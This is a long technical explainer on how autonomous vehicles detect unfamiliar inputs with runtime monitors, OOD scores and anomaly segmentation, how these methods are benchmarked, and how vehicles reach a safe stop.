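# How autonomous vehicles detect unexpected inputs and stop safely, and how this is verified

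## What a learned driving system is and when its inputs are unexpected

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that computers can drive without a person at the controls, on some or all roads. The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering body that writes many of the car industry's standards. The document defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, had recorded more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

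Much of the software in autonomous vehicles consists of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers (weights). A training procedure sets the weights using examples. A *learned component* is a part of the driving software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Learned components can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and engineers cannot list all such inputs in advance.

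### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a woman is pushing a pram off the kerb. In the sensing stage, a camera captures a frame, which is still only a grid of colour values. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses to give the shape of the scene, and radar measures the speed of moving objects.

Next, in the perception stage, a detector network turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold the engineers chose. If the woman's box scores just below the threshold, the later stages receive a list without her and no sign that anything is missing. Other networks detect lane markings, signs and traffic lights. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a typical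 architecture with eight separate vision components in its perception stage.

Prediction estimates where each listed object could go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point, and here it should pick one that ends before the crossing. Control turns the trajectory into steering angles and brake pressure. Each stage uses the previous stage's output largely uncorrected, so early mistakes carry through to later stages. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists this accumulation of errors among the main weaknesses of the modular design.

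End-to-end systems merge the steps into one network, which takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or the driving commands themselves. Training adjusts all the network's weights together towards good driving. Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN steered this way in the late 1980s, as did NVIDIA's DAVE-2 in 2016. Systems such as UniAD, which Xu and colleagues call modular end-to-end, keep recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them jointly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that map images directly to actions as opaque and sensitive to shifts in their input data.

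Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla has scrapped its older code in favour of an end-to-end architecture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a second part (a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini) interprets rare scenes, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Although training signals run through the whole model, it also outputs explicit objects and road elements. A second program can check a trajectory against these, whereas a network that goes straight from pixels to a steering angle offers little to check except the angle.

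Waymo emphasizes this difference. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in promoting its rival design, but the point about checkable outputs holds regardless of who makes it.

### Why nobody can check a network line by line

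Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a written specification. Reviewers trace each line of code through the design to the requirement it serves, and testers run every branch. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains why this approach fails for neural networks under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults. Engineers don't write the rule a network uses to recognise a pedestrian. Any such rule is spread across the network's weights, so reviewers can't identify which weights serve a given requirement. Running every branch reveals little, because a typical network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, whether its answer is right or wrong. The paper cites a 2017 analysis which found that about 40% of the standard's software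 safety methods do not apply to machine learning.

According to the National Academies, training examples take the place of the specification. They are always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible image paired with every possible lidar scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that the output for an input between training examples will lie between their correct answers. Training does not guarantee this. One network meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Training also tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so a component can score well overall and still fail on rare cases that matter.

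Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a component or system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, which checks that the requirements and the finished system are adequate for the real world. Suppose a detector is required to find 99.9% of the pedestrians within 50 metres in a set of test images. Engineers verify the detector by measuring that rate. Validation includes checking whether the images show people in wheelchairs and whether 50 metres is enough at the car's top speed. When the specification is a set of examples, a good verification result is informative only to the extent that the examples are well chosen.

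### Where a system should work, and who takes over

Developers reduce the problem by restricting where a system drives. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The edge of a domain can be blurry. In another example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are worn and continues using its map and the car ahead. It prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay missing for longer.

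SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how driving is divided between the system and a human. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it all the time. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its operational design domain (ODD). The person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must respond when the system signals for help. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after that signal. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, drives and handles its own failures inside its ODD without needing a human to step in.

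*Fallback* is how the system or a human responds when the system fails or leaves its ODD. The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. For a Level 4 vehicle, that may mean stopping in its lane, pulling onto the shoulder or returning to its depot, depending on what has gone wrong. Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A Level 3 system, for example, may be able to stop by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but it cannot guarantee this everywhere in its ODD.

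A Level 4 vehicle can also request *remote assistance*, which is advice or confirmation from a human outside the vehicle. The remote assistant does not normally steer or brake the vehicle. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

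SAE's definitions tie fallback to a malfunction or an exit from the ODD, so they fit poorly when a network misreads a strange object on a permitted street in good weather. The car is still within its ODD, and the network has run exactly as built. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction, and engineers call the field *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) after it.

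### Unfamiliar, out of domain, wrong or dangerous

"Unexpected" can mean four things, and much confusion about monitoring comes from failing to distinguish them. The following invented cases each fit exactly one of the four meanings. They all involve a driverless taxi whose operational design domain (ODD) is the mapped streets of one city district, in daylight and dry weather.

| What happens | Unlike the training data | Outside the ODD | Network errs | Dangerous |
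|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has covered a parked car in artificial turf; the detector still reports a car | Yes | No | No | No |
| The taxi strays one street past the edge of its district, onto an empty road like all the others | No | Yes | No | No |
| The detector labels an ordinary parked van a truck; the taxi passes it with the same gap | No | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary car runs a red light towards the taxi; the detector reports it correctly and at once | No | No | No | Yes |

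An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is an input unlike the data on which developers trained a learned component. This definition leaves open how different an input must be to count. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows photographs from a standard test set at increasing brightness and gives a network's accuracy at each level. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose to 2, 3 and 4. At factor 2 the pictures already look different, but the network still gets four in five right, so a monitor that rejected everything from factor 2 upwards would discard mostly correct answers at factor 2.

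Guérin and colleagues therefore define the target by the network's errors. Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on every input outside the scope D_f and on no other. This scope is specific to one network, since another network trained on the same data for the same ODD will probably err on different inputs. On the road, the correct output Ω(x) is not available for comparison, so many monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is instead. They therefore reject unfamiliar inputs that the network would have handled and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong.

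Training data may also not match the ODD, even when developers intend it to. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) examined a public set of 12,212 synthetic images for training a network that finds runways during landing. They compared the aircraft's position and angles in each image with the intended ODD. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, were inside it, and they removed the other 4,344 before training. Otherwise, a monitor built on that data would have treated views outside the ODD as normal. Inputs inside the ODD can also be missing from the training data. The National Academies point out that new kinds of objects and vehicles appear within the ODD on public roads, and they want one detector for novelty and a separate one for the limits of the ODD.

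How dangerous a situation is depends on speed, distance, the road surface and what everyone on the road does next, so it cannot be judged from a single image. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with clear lanes beside it. Driving past may be a bad idea even if every measurement of free space is correct.

On real roads the conditions often arrive together. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but the network may not learn it. And some signs may go unlearned because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. A check on the car's location would catch the Chinese sign, and a measure of unfamiliarity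 might catch the rare one. Neither is likely to catch a sign that was well represented in the data and that the network failed to learn anyway. (Hodge and colleagues call all of these out-of-distribution, which is a broader use of the term than the one here.)

### Monitors, safety cages and the chain from noticing to stopping

A *monitor* is software that runs beside a learned component and checks, while the vehicle is driving, whether the component's input or output can be trusted. Dario and colleagues place monitors at different points. Before the network runs, rules can compare the vehicle's position and other conditions with the operational design domain (ODD). A statistical check can compare the image with the training images. After the network runs, another check can look for signs of error in its internal values or output.

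Detecting an unexpected input improves safety only if something then acts on it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats the corrective action as part of the monitor's job and names simplicity as a key characteristic, because a simple mechanism is easier to make reliable. A *safety cage*, also known by older names such as safety bag and safety kernel, is a monitor with the authority to reject an output or trigger a safe action. Waymo's vehicles have a similar mechanism, a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and, in Waymo's words, "acts as a hard backstop". The layer is itself AI-based, which is in tension with the demand for simplicity, and Waymo's post gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or lets a bad trajectory through.

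Those two figures would matter because every monitor makes mistakes. A *false alarm* is a warning about an input that the system would have handled safely. A *missed detection* is either a dangerous input or error that passes without a warning, or an object that the perception system fails to report, like the woman with the pram when her box falls below the threshold. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

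To contain a failure, the vehicle has to notice that something is unexpected, decide what to do about it and, if it cannot go on, stop safely. It may also have options between driving on as normal and stopping. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies would have the vehicle slow down and move closer, which may allow it to identify the object, and give a wide margin to anything novel that looks able to move. An alarm that comes too late for the vehicle to brake is of little use, and so is a prompt stop in an unsafe place. Waymo's 2026 safety recalls provide some of the evidence on how well these steps work in traffic.

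Developers also have to show before deployment that the chain will work. They usually do so with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards guide what it should cover. Evidence is hard to get for the first link, detecting unexpected inputs. Engineers can keep some known unusual inputs out of the training data, run the novelty detector on them and count how many it flags. The count predicts performance on the road only if those inputs resemble the unexpected ones the vehicle will meet there, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can test this resemblance before deployment.

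## How a monitor measures that an image or object is unfamiliar

Most monitors for unfamiliar inputs reduce an image, or what a network computed from it, to a single number called an *out-of-distribution (OOD) score*, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can come from the network's output, from its internal values, from a comparison of several networks, or from a separate network trained only to redraw normal images. Researchers developed the best-known scores between about 2016 and 2022 for classifiers, networks that assign a whole image to one of a fixed list of classes. They then adapted the scores to the pixels and objects of street scenes.

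### Softmax confidence and energy

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f_1, …, f_K into positive values that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

The network's answer is the class with the largest value, and that value is called the *maximum softmax probability*. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used it as a score, treating inputs with lower values as more suspicious. The score takes almost no extra computation because the network already produces it. The paper also showed that it is a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Another, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as cars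 and birds), averaged 80% on the test images it got wrong. The score is useful only because correct answers tend to get even higher values.

Softmax also discards information about the overall level of the logits. Suppose a network produces the logits (10, 2, 1) for car, pedestrian and cyclist in one image, and (2, −6, −7) in another. Every logit is 8 lower in the second image, which multiplies each exponential by e⁻⁸. This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the confidence in "car" is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.9995, in both images.

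Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the overall level of the logits by using the *energy* instead:

E(x) = −log[exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

The energy is about −10 for the first image and −2 for the second. The monitor treats images with higher energy as less familiar, so a threshold of −6 would accept the first image and reject the second. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, where the house number was unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's confidence was almost the same for both, at 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

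One argument is that logits tend to be higher on familiar images because training raises the logit of the correct class. Training does not guarantee this, because the usual objective depends only on the softmax values. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves those values unchanged, so the objective does not fix the logits' overall level. Energy falls as the logits rise, and developers can enforce an energy gap between familiar and unrelated images. They train the model further on a collection of unrelated images, with a penalty whenever a familiar image has high energy or an unrelated one has low energy.

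### Distance from the training data

Just before its last layer, a classifier represents each image as a list of several hundred numbers, called a feature vector. Images that the network treats as similar have vectors close together, so a vector far from those of all the training images suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the training vectors of each class c to get a centre μ_c. They also computed a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. For a new image with feature vector z, the score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest centre:

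M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse of the covariance matrix Σ converts distance into units of normal variation. For example, a class might be centred on (0, 0) and have two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre, but their scores are 9/4 = 2.25 and 9/0.25 = 36, because a value of 3 is ordinary for the first feature and extreme for the second.

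The formula assumes that the vectors of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on their network's features and found that they did not have this form. Their own score makes no such assumption. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 and stored the vectors of all the training images. For a new image they sorted the distances to the stored vectors and took the k-th smallest:

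r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

One experiment with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 used k = 50, measuring the distance from an input to its fiftieth-nearest neighbour. Using the fiftieth neighbour instead of the nearest keeps one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. The vehicle would have to carry the stored vectors, but software can search even very large collections in milliseconds.

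### Disagreement and failed reconstruction

Another approach is to train several networks for the same task and check whether they agree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The networks tend to agree where the training examples determine the answer, but they extrapolate differently far from those examples.

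The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. A common measure of disagreement is their standard deviation, which *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses for telescope images:

s(x) = √[(1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²]

Here M is the number of networks, p_m is the probability from network m, and p̄ is the average. If five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. If all five give 0.6, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero, so the average alone does not show whether the networks disagree.

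For a quantity such as distance, each network outputs an estimate μ_m and its own variance σ_m². The variance of the ensemble is the average of the σ_m² plus the variance of the estimates. Suppose five networks put a pedestrian at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres, each with a variance of 1 m². The total variance is 1 + 2 = 3 m², so the standard deviation is about 1.7 metres, compared with 1 metre for each network alone. The amount of computing grows in proportion to the number of networks. The networks also share training data, so all five can learn to use snow as evidence for bears and give the same wrong answer.

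An autoencoder does not need the driving network at all. It compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. Developers train it only on normal images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the n original pixel values x_i and the rebuilt values x̂_i:

R(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

A variational autoencoder, which treats the code as random, also gives a lower bound on the logarithm of an image's probability, which a monitor can use as the score instead. SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system, has an autoencoder monitor.

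*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested an autoencoder monitor called SelfOracle on the front-camera images of a simulated car. Warning signs appeared in images up to about six seconds before the car failed. The paper cautions that the researchers had designed the tracks so that the disturbances grew smoothly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) raises the more basic objection that SelfOracle has no information about how the driving network works and shares only a training set with it. An ordinary-looking scene that the driving network gets wrong can therefore have a low reconstruction error.

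### Setting a threshold and grading a monitor

Developers can set a threshold using familiar images alone. For example, they might score 1,000 familiar images that they kept out of training and set the threshold so that 950 pass. The false-alarm rate will then be about 5% on images like these. In such tests, a warning about any familiar image counts as a false alarm, even if the network misclassifies the image. The developers still need to test the monitor on unfamiliar images to find out how many it will catch.

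Each threshold gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect monitor gives 100%. The AUROC lets researchers compare monitors without choosing a threshold, but it includes thresholds that no developer would use. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other, as hazards are on real roads.

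Many papers report a figure called FPR95, which has two opposite meanings. In research on road anomalies, it is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Researchers set the threshold so that the monitor finds 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels that it also flags. Liu et al. and Sun et al. instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, which is the rate of missed detections at a 5% false-alarm rate.

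Sun and colleagues compared the main scores in this way on one network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each score missed.

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Places | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
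| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Nearest neighbours did best on average, but the differences between test sets matter more. Mahalanobis distance caught nine in ten images of house numbers but missed more than eight in ten photographs of places, so a developer who tested only on house numbers would have chosen it with confidence. Performance also depends on the details of the method. When Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on house numbers, the plain version caught 54.5% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding a small calculated change to each image and combining several layers of the network raised this to 96.4%.

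The trade-off between *risk* and *coverage* shows how much a monitor improves the system it guards, which none of these figures does. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. If a network errs on 10 of 100 images and the monitor rejects 20 images, including 8 of the errors, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 10% to 2.5% (2 in 80). Rejecting 20 images at random would have left the risk at about 10%.

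### Early tests on driving images

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a common test for monitors, which they call supervisors. The test uses seven metrics and six pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, ranging from handwritten digits paired with letters to real daytime driving paired with night or rain. They demonstrated it with two monitors on three of the pairings.

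One monitor used softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar images. The network classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has some of the same classes. The monitor's AUROC was 0.857, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught only 28.4% of the unfamiliar images. To restore the network's original accuracy on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, the monitor could accept at most 22.6% of the inputs. Some answers were wrong even at the highest confidence, so no threshold could remove every error.

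The other monitor was a variational autoencoder trained on roughly 8,000 simulated images of a motorway in sunshine. Henriksson and colleagues tested it on the same kind of images, on copies with fog added, and on 488 simulated city scenes. The AUROC was 1 for both fog and city, meaning that the monitor's scores perfectly separated each set from the normal images. The city scenes scored closer to the normal images than the foggy ones did, a difference that AUROC does not measure. Fog and a change from motorway to city both alter most of the picture, so these results are weak evidence that the monitor would detect a tyre in the lane.

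The same group later put its monitor through a harder test in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023). They used three segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with 19 evaluation classes. For each class, the researchers fitted a mean and a covariance to the network's outputs on up to a million correctly labelled pixels. A new pixel's score was its Mahalanobis distance from the distribution of the class the network had predicted for it.

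They measured risk as 1 − IoU. IoU (intersection over union) is the area where prediction and truth agree, divided by the area that either covers. Their example safety requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% of pixels accepted. The table shows the range across the three networks.

| Test images | AUROC | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, German cities not used in training | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
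| KITTI-360 (validation part), Karlsruhe | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.61–0.73 | 0.06–0.6% |

The monitor was best at separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones on the images where the networks made the fewest errors. On the American images, it could meet the risk limit only by rejecting almost every pixel. On several of the collections, one network's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because the monitor was removing correct pixels before wrong ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the collections also differ in camera position and labelling rules. But the figures also overstate how well the monitor would perform in live use, because the researchers fitted the range of thresholds to each image separately, which they call infeasible there.

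### Finding the strange pixels in a street scene

A score for the whole image is a poor match for a small object on an otherwise normal road. *Anomaly segmentation* gives every pixel its own score. The simplest version applies softmax confidence at each pixel position (i, j):

S(i, j) = 1 − max over k of p_k(i, j)

Nearest-neighbour methods can also be applied to individual locations in an image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) stores feature vectors from locations in the training images. For each location in a new image, it averages the distances from that location's vector to the k closest stored vectors.

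The simple scores perform poorly on road scenes. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares methods by F1\*, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts whole objects so that large ones do not dominate the result. Softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance both scored below 15 on a test with varied anomalies and below 12 on a test with road obstacles. Mask2Anomaly, which works with regions instead of individual pixels, scored 69.8 on the obstacle test.

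Region-based methods build on segmentation networks that propose, for example, 100 candidate regions. Each region i has a probability m_i that a given pixel belongs to it, and a highest class probability c_i. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe a score that takes the minimum over all regions that the network confidently assigns to a known class:

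S = min over i of (1 − m_i · c_i)

If a road region with c_i = 0.95 includes a pixel with m_i = 0.9, the pixel's score is at most 0.145. A pixel that no known region includes keeps a score near 1. Yan and Elger then fill in the outline of the road region and treat any gap inside it as a possible obstacle. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If one of them fits with a confidence above 0.8, the gap counts as a known object such as a car. Otherwise it counts as an anomaly. The method needs no further training, but it relies on the observation that the twentieth candidate region corresponds to the road in the network they used. Anyone using another network would have to search for the road's candidate region again.

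Other methods do train on anomalies, usually artificial ones made by cutting objects out of general photo collections and pasting them into street scenes. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that networks trained this way learn to spot unusual textures. A traffic cone or rubbish bin has a familiar texture and is harmless at the roadside, but it is a hazard in the middle of a lane. Mu and colleagues therefore cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and placed them on the road, producing more than 6,000 training images. Their method uses the softmax score above to mark suspicious areas, and a small extra branch of the network examines only those areas.

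### What the road-anomaly benchmarks contain

This research often uses the same five test sets. The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan tests for kinds of object absent from the training classes, while its obstacle track includes any object on the road, known or unknown. The table combines Yan and Elger's description of the images with the results Mu and colleagues report for two 2026 methods, PixOOD and their own LARAD. Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all detection rates. The percentage after it is the false-alarm rate when the method detects 95% of anomalous pixels.

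| Test set | Images | PixOOD | LARAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly | 100 test images with varied unknown objects | 68.9; 54.33% | 96.6; 2.51% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle | 327 test images of small hazards, some at night or in bad weather | 88.9; 0.30% | 90.6; 0.07% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 images with animals, rocks, debris and the like | 96.4; 4.30% | 94.1; 3.96% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 validation images of real scenes with obstacles, many of them very small | 93.6; 0.54% | 77.8; 11.58% |
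| Fishyscapes Static | 30 validation images: street scenes with objects pasted in | not given | 98.0; 0.04% |

Progress has been fast. On the anomaly track, PEBAL, a leading method of 2022, had an average precision of 49.1 and flagged 40.8% of normal pixels. LARAD now has the highest precision on that track, and UNO, from 2024, has the lowest false-alarm rate, at 1.98%. On the obstacle track, MultiShiftSeg has the highest precision, at 95.3, and OoDDINO, from 2025, has the lowest false-alarm rate, at 0.05%.

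No method performs best on every benchmark, and the rankings can reverse completely. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found but far behind on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness on Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles. An early warning would help most with such obstacles, because an object that looks small in the image is often far away.

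Even these small percentages can represent serious errors. An image from the anomaly track has 1280 × 720 pixels, so a false-alarm rate of 2.51% is roughly 23,000 pixels per image on average, enough to fill a square with sides of 150 pixels. A monitor can also detect 95% of the anomalous pixels and still miss an entire object, because a cow near the camera can cover a hundred times as many pixels as a box far ahead. The false alarms that Mu and colleagues show include a carriage and distant mountains, neither of which resembled the training scenes.

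A vehicle can only use a method that runs fast enough. LARAD takes 0.073 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, and the other methods in Mu and colleagues' comparison take 0.18 to 0.37 seconds, though on different hardware. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about one metre in 0.073 seconds and five metres in 0.37. All five test sets consist of single images, so they can't be used to test whether a warning persists from frame to frame or flickers. Yan and Elger point to a newer collection of realistic synthetic video that includes measures of delay and of consistency over time.

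### Adding depth

All five test sets use cameras only. Lidar offers different evidence, because an object that rises above the road produces points higher than the road surface, whatever its colour or texture, while a shadow or painted marking does not. The points get farther apart with distance. A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart places its points about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so only one or two rows of points may land on a box 30 centimetres high.

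Methods that combine the sensors are less established. *ReinSeg* (2026) addresses anomaly segmentation in three dimensions with several kinds of sensor data. It cites a 2020 method that used lidar to guide the search for small obstacles in camera images, and AnoVox, a 2024 benchmark for anomaly detection with multiple sensors. Mu and colleagues mention two other systems that get depth from a pair of cameras instead. The public results are too scattered to establish how much adding depth improves on the best camera methods.

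### Predicting what a detector has missed

The woman with the pram, whom the detector missed, may not look unfamiliar, so her OOD score may well be normal. A monitor that predicts the detector's misses would help, and is closer to the model scope that Guérin and colleagues defined. Dario and colleagues list some early monitors of this kind, including one that predicts missed traffic signs. Another checks a detector's output for implausible sizes and positions, labels that flip between frames, and objects that suddenly vanish.

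Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on misses directly. They ran a widely used detector, YOLOv8, on about 64,000 photographs of people from COCO, a general photo collection. They labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person, counting a person as found when the IoU of the predicted and true boxes was at least 0.5. The monitor combines the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision network that learned from images without labels. It produces two vectors of 64 numbers, a for the detector and b for DINO, and measures the angle between them:

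s(x) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training pushes s towards 1 on safe photographs and down on unsafe ones. The monitor accepts an image if s is above 0.843, a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms. It is meant to raise an alarm by default. Two random vectors of this length are almost always nearly perpendicular, which puts s near 0, so two networks that produce unrelated outputs on a strange image would set off the alarm.

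The detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the new monitor accepted. When nearest neighbours or either of two other OOD scores, applied to the detector's features, was used to accept photographs instead, the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5%. These scores separated safe from unsafe photographs with an AUROC of at most 54.3%, little better than chance, compared with 92.9% for the new monitor. Unfamiliarity was therefore almost useless for predicting missed people in familiar images. The OOD scores were not trained on labelled misses, so a fairer comparison is with a simpler monitor trained with the same labels on DINO features alone, which reached 69.1%.

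The advantage shrinks on new kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold for six other collections: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos, and photographs in rain, snow or fog. The share of people found in accepted images rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, and from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather. The paper concludes that recall stays at 85% on new domains, which contradicts these results. Unfamiliar images evidently make the two vectors unrelated less reliably than the designers assumed.

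Some of the gain on ordinary photographs may also come from rejecting crowded images. A photograph counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, which is more likely when there are twenty people than when there is one. A car that treated every crowded pavement as a failure would make little progress in a city. The alarm applies to the whole image and does not locate the missed person, so the planner cannot respond by leaving more room on one side. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay in a moving vehicle to future work.

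## How a vehicle checks its sensors, operating conditions and the meaning of a scene

A vehicle can also detect problems without scoring how unfamiliar an image is. It can check whether its sensors still work, whether they agree with each other and with the map, and whether the objects it detects are physically plausible. It can also track whether the road and weather are still within its operational design domain (ODD). Many of these checks use quantities with a physical meaning, such as metres or seconds, so engineers can reason about where to set the thresholds.

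### Blocked and dazzled sensors

A camera check rates the image quality of raw frames, either for the whole frame or for each part of it. The software can count saturated pixels, which have reached the highest value the camera can record, and measure how sharp the edges are. It can also look for patches that have not changed after several seconds of driving. These are probably dirt, because mud on a lens stays in the same place in the frame while the scene behind it moves. These checks are unreliable when the camera sees mostly overcast sky or snow, which has few edges and hardly changes, much like the image from a covered lens.

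Developers can train a network to recognise dirt instead. *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a public collection of fisheye images from cars, includes labels that separate clean parts of the lens from transparent, semi-transparent and opaque soiling. A network trained on such labels can learn to spot water drops, which blur an image without darkening it. But the network may fail on kinds of dirt missing from its training images.

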